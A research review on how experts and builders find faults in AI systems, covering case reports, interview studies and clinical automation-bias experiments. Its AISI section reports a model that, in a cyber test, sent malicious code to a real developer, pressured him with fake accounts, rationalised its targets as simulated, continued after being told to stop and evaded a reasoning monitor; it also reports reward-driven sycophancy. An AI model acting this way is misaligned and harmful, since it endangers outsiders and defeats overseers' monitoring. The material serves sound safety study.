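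The testers were experienced model designers who knew the company's written standard for how its models should behave, so the case does not show what a psychologist or a teacher would have noticed. Their hands-on testing never explicitly flagged the fault, sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. Such unease is hard to act on because odd models are common during development and testers can talk themselves into thinking a model is good or bad, according to the AI newsletter Interconnects. OpenAI's account does not mention how often testers felt the same about updates that turned out fine, so it is hard to know how much weight their unease deserved at the time.

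Finding the cause took knowledge of how OpenAI trains its models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. This update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also believes that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI presented this as an early assessment, so the exact contribution of each change remains uncertain.

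The thumbs-up was a proxy target, like cost in the hospital algorithm, because people sometimes approve of answers that are bad for them. The trial with users did not reveal the problem because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up data, along with users' preferences and usage patterns, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well in it.

OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on the Sunday after the release. It then restored the previous version, which took about a day. It also decided to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good.

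### Anthropic's three infrastructure faults

In early August 2025, some users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. The complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual feedback, and the company began investigating only late in the month, when the complaints had become more frequent. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the problems to three separate faults in the software and hardware that run the models.

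| Fault | What happened | Who was affected | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Some requests went to servers configured for much longer inputs | 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first, and 16% in the worst hour | Engineers corrected the routing, starting on 4 September |
| Corrupted output | A wrong setting occasionally made very unlikely characters probable, so Thai or Chinese script could appear in an English answer | Some requests to three models between 25 August and 2 September | Engineers reversed the change on 2 September |
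| Word selection | A fault in a compiler, which turns engineers' code into machine instructions, could discard the most probable next word | Some requests to Haiku 3.5, and possibly to two other models | Engineers reversed the change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September |

Users could see that something was wrong without special training, but Anthropic's tests had not detected it, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and a test that scores only the final answer can miss it. The faults also overlapped. The routing error began on 5 August and grew much worse on 29 August, when engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers. Because the system tended to send the same person to the same server, some people had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message to the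 company's programming tool sent to the wrong kind of server.

The word-selection fault was hard to trace from its symptoms. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, then picks at random from the more likely ones. Anthropic used an approximate method to find those words quickly, but under certain conditions it returned completely wrong results. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this problem by accident until August, when engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the reason for it. The same prompt could then work once and fail the next time, depending on which operations had run just before and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. Engineers eventually reproduced the fault in a short piece of code, which they sent to the compiler's maintainers.

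No user could have done this, however well they knew their own field. But users' complaints continued to help after the first reports. Once the engineers had dealt with Haiku 3.5, they noticed complaints about Opus 3 that matched the same fault, and reversed the change there too. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, so they often could not see the answers they needed to reproduce. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests, and said it would run them continuously on the live system and build tools for investigating complaints while protecting users' privacy.

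### The UK AI Security Institute's test incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing how well several advanced models could carry out cyberattacks. The models had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against misuse were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), its model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the maintainer refused the code, and AISI (2026) says that no real-world harm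 resulted.

AISI's security team noticed the incident on 28 July, when it saw unusual data transfers leaving the institute's research systems. The test was part of the cause. According to Cyber Daily, AISI said that it had set up the tasks incorrectly, with no apparent solution, and that this pushed the models towards more transgressive approaches. The institute also said it had not previously been clear that models trained to behave well needed explicit instructions not to deceive people.

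In August, AISI could not yet tell when Mythos 5 knew that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). During the run, the model had referred to the people it targeted as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it had simply been mistaken about this, better information should have stopped it.

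Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested that explanation for AISI. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary to stay within its memory limit. The researchers went back to the moment before the model submitted the code and edited this summary. They added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, then let the model continue with a simulated internet. With all 16 added, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

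Yet once the summary contained about four of the additions, the model usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person, so ignorance cannot be the whole explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model engaged in a kind of "motivated reasoning", reaching conclusions that allowed it to finish the task. For instance, it argued that a project containing instructions for an AI coding assistant must belong to an AI agent, though anyone familiar with software development would know that human programmers keep such files too. The researchers listed 15 such invalid arguments, all supporting the view that the maintainer was simulated.

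AISI and Anthropic shared their findings, and a few researchers on each side could read the unredacted transcripts. AISI also had the models' full written reasoning and could run the same tests on OpenAI's models. It lacked information about training, so it describes its evidence for a cause in training as indirect. Anthropic can examine its own models more closely. In a September 2026 assessment of four other incidents, in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests, it studied training data and the models' internal activity. Even with this access, Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning, although adding more training on good behaviour reduced it.

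XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about why newer models behaved better. In AISI's 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% or less for three newer Anthropic models. Better training could explain the drop. The newer models were also much more likely to suspect they were being tested, which Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of runs, and this may partly explain their better behaviour. AISI's results cannot separate these explanations. Anthropic's September work gives some support to the training explanation, but the models may have suspected they were being tested there too.

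Anthropic analysed three of its own incidents in depth and checked whether automated monitors that read a model's reasoning would have caught them. They would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the surroundings as simulated. A person reading a reasoning trace could be misled in the same way, so reviewers need to check an agent's stated reasons against what it could see and what it did.

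AISI is adding live monitoring and tighter network controls to its tests. It has also searched about 40,000 past transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews. Anthropic now tests its models before release on exercises that have no permitted solution. METR, an independent evaluator, will also review the transcripts.

### How far case reports can be trusted

People write case reports because something failed, which affects what the cases seem to have in common. In most of them, the builders' measurements looked good before the trouble began, but a fault that a test catches before release usually causes no incident to report. The cases therefore show that a model can score well and still have serious faults, but they don't show how often tests catch faults. We also can't tell from them how often domain experts miss a fault, because a fault that everyone misses is not reported either.

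Most reports also lack a denominator, the number of times a failure could have happened. The sepsis study is an exception because the researchers counted every hospital stay, including those without an alert. AISI's 9 runs out of 43 are also a proper rate, but the test had the safeguards off and no apparent solution, so the rate is a poor guide to ordinary use. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and found no further incidents as severe as its four. Those transcripts come from many kinds of test and training run, so dividing four by their total would not give a meaningful risk.

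Outsiders investigated the sepsis model and the health-cost algorithm. In the other cases, the main account comes from an organisation that built the system or ran the test and has a reputation to protect. OpenAI's admission that it overrode its own testers is fairly credible because it reflects badly on the company. Its explanation of the cause is harder to check because outsiders cannot repeat the training. Anthropic's account of its own incidents changed within two months. In July 2026 it described the first three as closer to operational failures, in which Claude believed that its targets were part of a simulation. By September it had concluded that the reasoning was biased, and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the model said it believed. Its first search had also missed the fourth incident, which was found while staff were gathering transcripts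 for METR.

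## Interviews and observation: how mixed teams find and fix faults

Interviews and observation cover the routine work in which people notice faults, argue about them and sometimes fix them, whereas case reports start from a failure. Seven studies published since 2020 draw on interviews with about 170 people in total, most of whom build AI systems. In an eighth, a researcher joined a development team for twelve weeks. The eight studies suggest that someone in or near a team often knows what is wrong with a system, but the people who could fix it don't get this information or get it in a form they can't use.

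### What researchers had found by 2021

Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies about interpretability, or how well people can understand a model's behaviour. Most were data scientists and engineers, in fields such as banking and healthcare. Earlier research had mostly studied whether an explanation brought one person's mental model (their idea of how the system works) closer to the actual system. The interviewees described comparing the mental models of several people. For example, a data scientist might expect a patient's age to matter most, while a physician expects a blood test to. They can find a fault when they examine the model together and see that it depends on neither.

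One healthcare data scientist said that such discussions sometimes revealed an input that was coded wrongly or was distorting the predictions. A physician who worked on a model for predicting deaths met its builders about every three weeks. The physician looked beyond overall accuracy for errors with serious consequences, such as missing a critical patient in intensive care. When an expert and a model disagree, however, either may be wrong. Some interviewees wanted explanations so that people could learn from the model when it predicted better than they did.

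Nahar, Zhou and colleagues (2021) interviewed 45 people in 28 organisations for *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems*. They found that teams had trouble agreeing on requirements, obtaining and understanding training data, and fitting the model into the rest of the software. Thirteen organisations built a model first and designed a product around it later. Another 13 started with the product, but often didn't turn its requirements into clear instructions for the people building the model. In both groups, model builders usually received little more than an accuracy target and some rules about data security. One model builder recalled a project manager who wanted to claim that the model produced no false positives.

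Vague requirements cause trouble again after release. If nobody wrote down what the model should do, a team has no agreed way to decide whether a complaint describes a fault.

Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, traced later failures back to data. In mid-2020 they interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States and four African countries who worked on problems such as cancer diagnosis and landslide detection. Of these, 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", a data problem that sets off further problems. The most common kind, which 54.7% reported, came from changes in the physical world, such as wind moving a traffic camera or oil getting on a lens, which a model could mistake for cancer. These cascades could take two or three years to appear. In addition, 43.4% had experienced cascades that began when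 builders made decisions about data without the necessary expertise in the field. These groups overlap, because 45.3% had experienced two or more cascades.

*When the Machine Meets the Expert* (Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2021) describes developers who set out to build a hiring tool without domain experts and had to bring them back.

### Seeing a failure without finding its cause

The causes of faults are harder to find in products built on large language models. *Results-Actionability Gap* examines this problem through 19 interviews conducted between February and May 2025. The participants worked at companies ranging from tiny start-ups to very large firms, and they described ten practices for judging whether a product works.

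| Practice | What it involves | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| "Vibe checks" | Trying out the system and judging its outputs by feel | 12 |
| User feedback | Thumbs up or down, complaints, watching people use the product | 17 |
| Expert evaluation | Domain experts review outputs and help decide what to look for | 15 |
| Automated tests | Standard metrics or an LLM judge | 13 |
| Extracting criteria | Turning a vague word such as "useful" into something people can check | 14 |
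| Choosing metrics | Picking measures that the team can explain and act on | 14 |
| Building reusable tools | Turning one-off checks into repeatable tests | 11 |
| Alignment | Meetings to agree on what everyone means by a criterion | 13 |
| Documentation | Recording definitions, prompts and decisions | 6 |
| Advocacy | Persuading managers that evaluation deserves time and money | 10 |

Teams relied heavily on human judgement. One participant called public benchmarks "bordering on useless" for his product. Another scored outputs out of ten in a spreadsheet, but said the scores ultimately depended on whether the text felt right. Only six participants described recording their methods for later use, so a team that meets the same fault twice may have to start again.

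Of the 19 participants, 17 had trouble turning evidence that something was wrong into a repair, a problem the researchers call the "results-actionability gap". Sometimes the evidence was only an overall impression. One team tested a chatbot with people from different backgrounds, and a young Black woman found it patronizing. The team accepted her criticism but couldn't tell from it whether to change the prompt's tone, the chatbot's persona, the length of its answers or the order of the conversation.

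At other times the team had a precise score, but any of several components could have caused it. One data scientist said the cause might be a combination of six things rather than the language model itself, and that a team then has to develop a separate set of tests to find it. Another participant found it "just easier to redo the whole thing."

The invented clinic would be in the same position if it knew only that 90% of its assistant's intervals were acceptable. A bad search, a bad prompt or an outdated protocol could each produce that figure. The trace narrowed down the cause only after a nurse saw that the page was meant for other patients.

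The researchers suggest remedies based on the teams that coped best. During design, a team can write down how each component is likely to fail, how anyone would notice, and what the team could then adjust. It can ask domain experts to explain why an output is wrong, not just mark it wrong, and log their explanations. It can also change one thing at a time and measure the effect before making another change.

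That last piece of advice works badly when two faults produce the same symptom. Suppose the clinic wants new patients back within three weeks, but the search returns the page for stable patients and the prompt tells the assistant to choose the longest interval allowed. If the engineer corrects only the search, the assistant finds the right page but books the two-month maximum. If the engineer corrects only the prompt, the assistant still reads twelve weeks off the wrong page. Both bookings fail a test for the three-week limit, so an engineer who undoes every change that doesn't pass would discard two good repairs. The engineer can avoid this by reading the trace after each change with someone who knows which page is right.

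One team reported that keeping evaluation records had saved it weeks. But nobody has compared teams that follow this advice with teams that don't.

### Twelve weeks with a team building a teaching chatbot

In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) observed events as they happened as well as asking people about them. One of the researchers worked inside a development team between June and August 2025, attended its daily meetings, read its messages and observed for 70.8 hours. The team, at a private American university, was building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. It had a project manager, a technical lead and a software engineer. The domain experts came mostly from the university's teaching centre, where consultants give lecturers this kind of advice in person.

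The developers first needed examples of good advice. They hoped to record real consultations, but learned that recording could discourage lecturers from taking part and damage their trust in the service. Staged conversations with four volunteers produced too little material, and the transcripts needed a lot of cleaning. The team then built a program that simulated a lecturer with a problem. Eighteen experts typed replies to it, producing more than 130 dialogues.

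That was still too few to train the model, so the developers generated 1,000 synthetic dialogues in the same style. They had no time to check these and judged only the trained model's answers. If the synthetic dialogues contained bad advice that no expert would have given, the model could have learned it, and the team would have struggled to trace its source.

To test the chatbot, the developers wanted criteria that an LLM judge could apply to every answer. They drafted a list from published advice, found it too generic and asked experts to improve it in three 90-minute workshops, with two experts in each. The experts saw that the judge's scores sometimes differed from their own opinions. But they couldn't edit a criterion and immediately see how the scores changed, so they made only minor edits.

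Experts then began rating the chatbot's answers against the criteria. They had to read each conversation in full, decide which criteria applied and justify every rating. This was so tedious that the developers took over the rating, confident that the workshops had taught them how an expert would judge. The developers also adjusted the LLM judge's prompt until its rankings came closer to the human ones, although its scores could still shift when they added to the prompt.

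The developers also wanted to compare their chatbot with a standard GPT model. If most answers scored perfectly on a criterion, they reasoned that it might not be important and tried another. Dropping such criteria makes sense for comparing two models but is risky for troubleshooting, because a later change may break something that used to work every time. For example, a chatbot should always score perfectly on "does not repeat what another lecturer said in confidence", and the team would want to know at once if it stopped.

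The experts wanted to help but found the work hard. One could manage only two or three simulated conversations in a sitting before the problems started to repeat, and suggested speaking instead of typing. In the workshops, some experts kept judging the chatbot when their task was to improve the criteria another model would use to judge it. One expert needed a while to work out "what we were actually evaluating", and another wanted to see the criteria beforehand.

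They also worried about what would happen to their knowledge. One expert described giving the simulator "all my tips and tricks" even though it was trying to take the expert's job. The team paid the experts by the hour, but the experts' replies also shaped the synthetic dialogues and the trained model, where they became hard to trace to any one person. Szymanski and colleagues recommend telling experts in advance whether their contributions will be used for training, testing or the released product, and agreeing on limits with them.

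The experts took part largely because they trusted their own university, and said they would have been less comfortable helping a company. Companies that want similar help may have to offer more than hourly pay.

### What clinicians and builders want to know

Even when experts and builders talk, they may want different information. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands about software that supports clinical decisions. The clinicians wanted to know how to use and act on an output in their usual work, and their questions varied with their role and setting. The AI experts focused on technical characteristics and performance figures. Some clinicians also experimented to learn how the systems behaved.

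A performance figure such as 94% accuracy is little help to a clinician who has just seen a wrong output. The nurse at the invented clinic needs to know whom to call, whether to check other patients and whether she may stop using the assistant. The Dutch clinicians reported limited legal and organisational support for dealing with errors.

Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024) interviewed six developers and four users of machine-learning systems, in fields including healthcare and human resources, for *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*. One developer said, "personally, I cannot know if the model is doing the correct thing", and relied on the business side to judge that. Developers and users worked together closely, including on bug reports, when their organisation had built the system itself, and less closely when it had bought the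 system.

The interviews mainly concerned methods for tracing a model's behaviour to its training data, and they included too few people (ten) to show how large this difference is. The difference is still plausible. A nurse can walk down the corridor to an in-house engineer, whereas a complaint about a purchased product may pass through a help desk, a contract manager and the vendor's support staff, who may have no right to see the patient's record. Hospitals that bought Epic's sepsis model could see which patients fell ill, but only the vendor knew in detail how the model worked.

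### Where knowledge gets lost

Teams lose some of what they know about a model when one group hands it to another. A lead data scientist interviewed by Hong and colleagues had asked a coworker to look over a model's parameters before integration, and the coworker replied that the parameters from last time would do. When something then went wrong, the data scientist could not tell whether the model or the software around it was to blame, and called finding out "the grueling part".

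Data loses its context in the same way. In the organisations that Nahar and colleagues studied, the documentation was almost never good enough for builders to understand the data, and people kept the missing details in their heads. One builder faced tables with up to 10,000 features, which other teams had added without explanation. Another wanted a week or two with someone who knew the data, because without constant contact "you misinterpreted some things and you build on it." A small detail like the heart rate of zero in the pneumonia database can easily be lost this way. Outside labellers need context too. One participant reported that several labelling companies given the same unclear specification disagreed widely on the labels.

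Practitioners interviewed for *Zeno* found that a correct complaint can still be of little use to the person who has to reproduce the problem. One participant in *Results-Actionability Gap* said that a thumbs-down on a legal research tool doesn't reveal which of many possible mistakes the user saw. Some teams therefore add a menu of likely reasons. Busy users may not complain at all. Those who spoke to Nguyen and colleagues used a system when its suggestions helped, and otherwise reported a bug or ignored it. Even a clear report can be hard to resolve, because a developer who retrains the model may mistake a chance improvement for a fix.

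Builders find a group of related cases more useful than a single one. Nguyen and colleagues gave 31 developers a mock debugging tool that displayed training examples related to an error, and let them choose how many to see, from one to ten. The developers clearly preferred ten. The same is probably true of complaints, so a nurse who can describe five similar mistakes would help an engineer much more than a nurse who reports one. Someone has to collect the cases, and the practitioners interviewed for *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* often kept theirs as an informal list in a shared document.

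Many teams also involve experts too narrowly. Sambasivan and colleagues found that experts mostly helped collect data or troubleshoot, and seldom took part from start to finish. Builders often decided alone whether to discard records, correct values or merge data sets. In one Indian project, wildlife patrollers disputed a model's predictions of where poachers would strike. The builders learned only by working with the patrollers that the data left out most poaching attacks. The patrols were already short of resources, so following the model could have concentrated them in some areas and left others open to poachers. Asking the patrollers about the data before release might have prevented this problem.

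Finally, someone must have the authority to act on a warning. A participant in *Results-Actionability Gap* worked on governance at a large organisation, where her colleagues had chosen to measure "groundedness", or whether answers rest on the retrieved documents, because it was the measure they objected to least. When she asked what the team would do if its product scored 0.5, the best answer she got was that they would watch for trends. When she asked whether they would withdraw the product over bad scores, nobody answered.

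Another participant said that when an evaluation found problems late, everyone wanted to release the product anyway and deal with them afterwards. This left "known issues that nobody's ever going to invest in." Both teams had already been told about their problems, so a better reviewer would not have helped. They needed to agree, before the results came in, on what would stop a release and who would decide. OpenAI made a commitment of this kind after its sycophantic update.

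### What experts cost

Involving experts more can be slow and expensive. One practitioner interviewed for *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* could arrange human review only about once a month, although teams can change a prompt in minutes. At another company, three developers tried about 100 queries in sessions of one or two hours and settled on the prompt if the results looked good. Participants in *Results-Actionability Gap* also found specialists expensive to recruit. A team that has to wait for an expert before every change will make fewer changes, including good ones.

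In the chatbot project, the three workshops took nine expert-hours in total. One expert said they did two or three simulated conversations in 15 to 20 minutes, and at that pace 130 dialogues would take about 11 to 22 hours. Even with preparation and scheduling added, this is modest for a project that lasted months. The experts' ratings ended because the task was tedious, so a team should plan the tasks it gives experts as carefully as the hours.

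Experts can also mislead a project. All the experts in the chatbot project came from one university, so their criteria may reflect its habits. If an expert is wrong about the field, a builder who adjusts a model until the expert agrees with it will copy the mistake. Colleagues may not speak up, either. A design manager told Hong and colleagues that when enough people around you say they trust a system, the natural response is to agree and build on it.

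These are good reasons to use experts selectively. They are most useful for deciding which errors matter, explaining puzzling outputs and reviewing cases where the developers and an LLM judge disagree. Developers or an LLM judge can apply a settled rule to routine cases, provided that an expert rechecks some of them. Szymanski and colleagues recommend regular expert reviews of the system, so that experts stay involved when routine work is delegated.

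### Why these studies cannot measure reliability

These studies show how collaboration breaks down and sometimes how a team got round the problem. None compared failures after release between similar teams with and without experts, so they do not measure how much experts reduce a system's failure rate. The 92% that Sambasivan and colleagues report is the share of practitioners who had ever experienced a data cascade, not the rate at which a given system fails.

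Counts of reported faults alone would not show whether a domain expert helps a team find more of them. Suppose a team that works with a physician logs 30 faults in a month, while a similar team without one logs 10. The first team's product may be worse, or the physician may have noticed 20 faults of a kind that the second team missed. To find out which, someone would have to check random samples of both products' outputs by the same standard.

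The samples also overrepresent builders. Only two of the 45 people whom Nahar and colleagues interviewed were domain experts, and Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed only AI practitioners. Builders cannot describe faults that an expert noticed and never reported. Szymanski and colleagues heard from experts, but only in one team, and their study ended before the chatbot's release. In the other studies, the researchers recruited many participants through their own contacts, and people who agree to talk about evaluation for an hour probably care about it more than most.

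Still, builders in different studies and several countries described losing track of what their data meant, both before and after large language models arrived, so the problem is unlikely to be specific to one company. There is less evidence about agents, because the products in *Results-Actionability Gap* mostly answered questions, held conversations or summarised text. An agent takes more steps and uses more tools, which gives a team more places to look for the cause of a fault, but these interviews cannot show how much harder this makes the search.

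## Experiments: do experts notice a model's faults?

In an experiment, researchers can plant faults in a model's output and measure their effect on people's decisions, which they can't do in an interview. The results depend heavily on the setting. Experts who use a model in their ordinary work often accept its wrong answers, and explanations of those answers don't reliably help. But when given tools designed for auditing a model, experts have identified questionable patterns that nobody had reported before.

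### Wrong advice in ordinary work

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer when one's own judgement or other evidence should override it. Researchers first described it in aviation and later in medicine, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read short case descriptions (vignettes) that included examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. Every patient had acute respiratory failure, and the clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused it. Two cases came without AI advice, three with advice from a standard model, and three with advice from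 a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also saw an explanation, an image showing which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on.

| Advice | Diagnostic accuracy | Change from no advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanation | 77.4% | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 points |
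| Biased model with explanation | 63.9% | −9.1 points |

The harm from biased advice was far larger than the small benefit from good advice. Explanations reduced the loss from biased advice by an estimated 2.3 points, but this could be chance, since the plausible range ran from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Sarah Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the explanations for the biased model to look obviously wrong by showing the model focused on areas unrelated to the illness. Clinicians who saw these explanations had evidence of the fault but still relied on the model.

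Experience only partly protects experts from being misled by a model's wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. These figures compare wrong suggestions with right ones, so they don't show how much wrong suggestions reduced accuracy compared with no suggestions.

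Newer trials use language models, which give their advice in fluent prose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate a language model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

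Physicians who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. They listed the correct diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. If the errors did not affect scores in the three cases without them, the loss in the other three was about twice the average. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. Physicians who never looked at a recommendation could not have been misled by it, so the effect on those who did was probably even larger.

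Primary care physicians seemed to resist wrong advice much better in a study of skin disease. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 153 physicians each diagnosed 12 photographs before and after receiving AI advice, which was wrong for two or three of the photographs. The wrong advice barely changed their accuracy. In a separate, easier task, 623 members of the public tried to tell melanoma from an ordinary mole. Their accuracy dropped by 14.6 points when the AI gave a wrong answer without an explanation, and by 21.1 points when a language model explained the wrong answer. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article about the study from Columbia DBMI, describes expertise as a protection against wrong advice.

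The photographs were so difficult, however, that the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without help, so bad advice had little room to lower their scores. Better evidence that expertise protects against bad advice comes from 320 medical students who did the same task and relied on the AI more than the physicians did.

Even the physicians' resistance weakened when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own. With a language-model explanation, the share of physicians who were right only when the AI was right rose by 19 percentage points. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. This may protect independent judgement, but the order did not measurably change either group's final accuracy.

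Following a model's advice is often sensible. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (2025), Goh, Bunning and colleagues asked 50 American physicians about a patient with chest pain, then gave them unaltered advice from GPT-4. Average scores rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw a white man play the patient, and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black woman. A doctor who rejected all advice would avoid every planted error but lose gains like these, so doctors need to be able to tell which advice to reject.

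### Whether explanations help experts reject bad advice

An explanation ought to help experts notice a model's faults by exposing bad reasons for its predictions. Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, tested this with 35 Canadian neurosurgeons, 21 of whom were still in training. Each received 25 brain scans and decided for each one whether the tumour was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade of glioma, or a lower-grade glioma. They answered first without help, then saw the AI's prediction and could change their answer. Finally, they saw a heat map, a coloured overlay marking the areas that had influenced the prediction most, and could change their answer again.

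The doctors' average accuracy was 82.5% on their own, 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw the heat map. The gain from the heat map was too small to distinguish from chance. The AI alone scored 88.0%, so doctors using it were about as accurate as the AI by itself. These averages combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, but the researchers also counted individual decisions, which shows what happened when it was wrong.

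| What the neurosurgeon had seen | Correct when the AI was right (670 decisions) | Correct when the AI was wrong (89 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Scan only | 576 (86%) | 50 (56%) |
| Scan and prediction | 612 (91%) | 42 (47%) |
| Scan, prediction and heat map | 616 (92%) | 43 (48%) |

After seeing the prediction, the doctors corrected 36 wrong decisions and changed eight correct ones to wrong. The heat map should then have helped them reverse those eight errors, but the number of correct answers in the right-hand column rose by only one.

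Jin and colleagues attribute this to heat maps showing where the model found something important, but not what it found there or why that should indicate one grade over another. How convincing a map looks can also be a poor guide to whether the prediction is correct. When the neurosurgeons rated how closely each map matched their own judgement, one map for a correct prediction averaged only 3.1 out of 10, while another for a prediction that counted as wrong averaged 6.7, although the researchers doubted that scan's recorded grade. About two-thirds of the doctors wanted a map for fewer than 30% of the scans, but they were more likely to want one when they disagreed with the AI.

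A written explanation can describe clinical signs that a heat map doesn't show. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation. The researchers conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors.

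Their other results only weakly support that conclusion. GPT-4 was right more often when it wrote out its reasoning (80% of cases, compared with 75% without it), so the radiologists who saw that reasoning had better advice. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, they gave the same wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time, much like radiologists who saw only a diagnosis (25% to 31%). The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained after one statistical adjustment for the model's correctness, but disappeared when the researchers kept only the cases in which every version of the advice was right or every version was wrong.

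Another group received a list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, a format that resembles how doctors reason. These radiologists still followed a wrong first suggestion 63% to 80% of the time. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians' answers often stayed the same or got worse after a biased response from a language model, and showing them the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect.

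Some experiments do find that explanations help. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays and scored 83.8% with explanations, compared with 79.1% for those who saw only the AI's predictions. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports a smaller gain among 76 dermatologists, from 79.9% to 82.7%; 34 of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. But accuracy can rise even if doctors catch no more of the model's errors, because an explanation may persuade a hesitant doctor to accept a correct answer.

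The kind of explanation may account for some of the disagreement. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Several studies linked better results to explanations that used comparable examples or named clinical concepts. Heat maps and similar methods more often improved clinicians' opinion of the AI, but their effects on clinicians' decisions were less clear. The reviewers call the evidence "methodologically fragile".

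Telling people which answers to doubt may work better than explaining every answer. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases using recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. But the traffic light depends on the other models detecting the error. They may easily detect one that researchers inserted but miss a natural error that all the models tend to make.

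### Builders misread explanations too

Even builders, who know how models work, can misuse explanations of them. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists using interpretability tools, which display how a model arrives at its predictions, and surveyed another 197. The data scientists trusted the tools too much and often misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. One of the tools displayed the same general kind of readable model that had revealed the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data. Those earlier graphs were useful because someone asked why asthma should protect a patient, and a builder who takes a graph as reassurance may never ask such a question.

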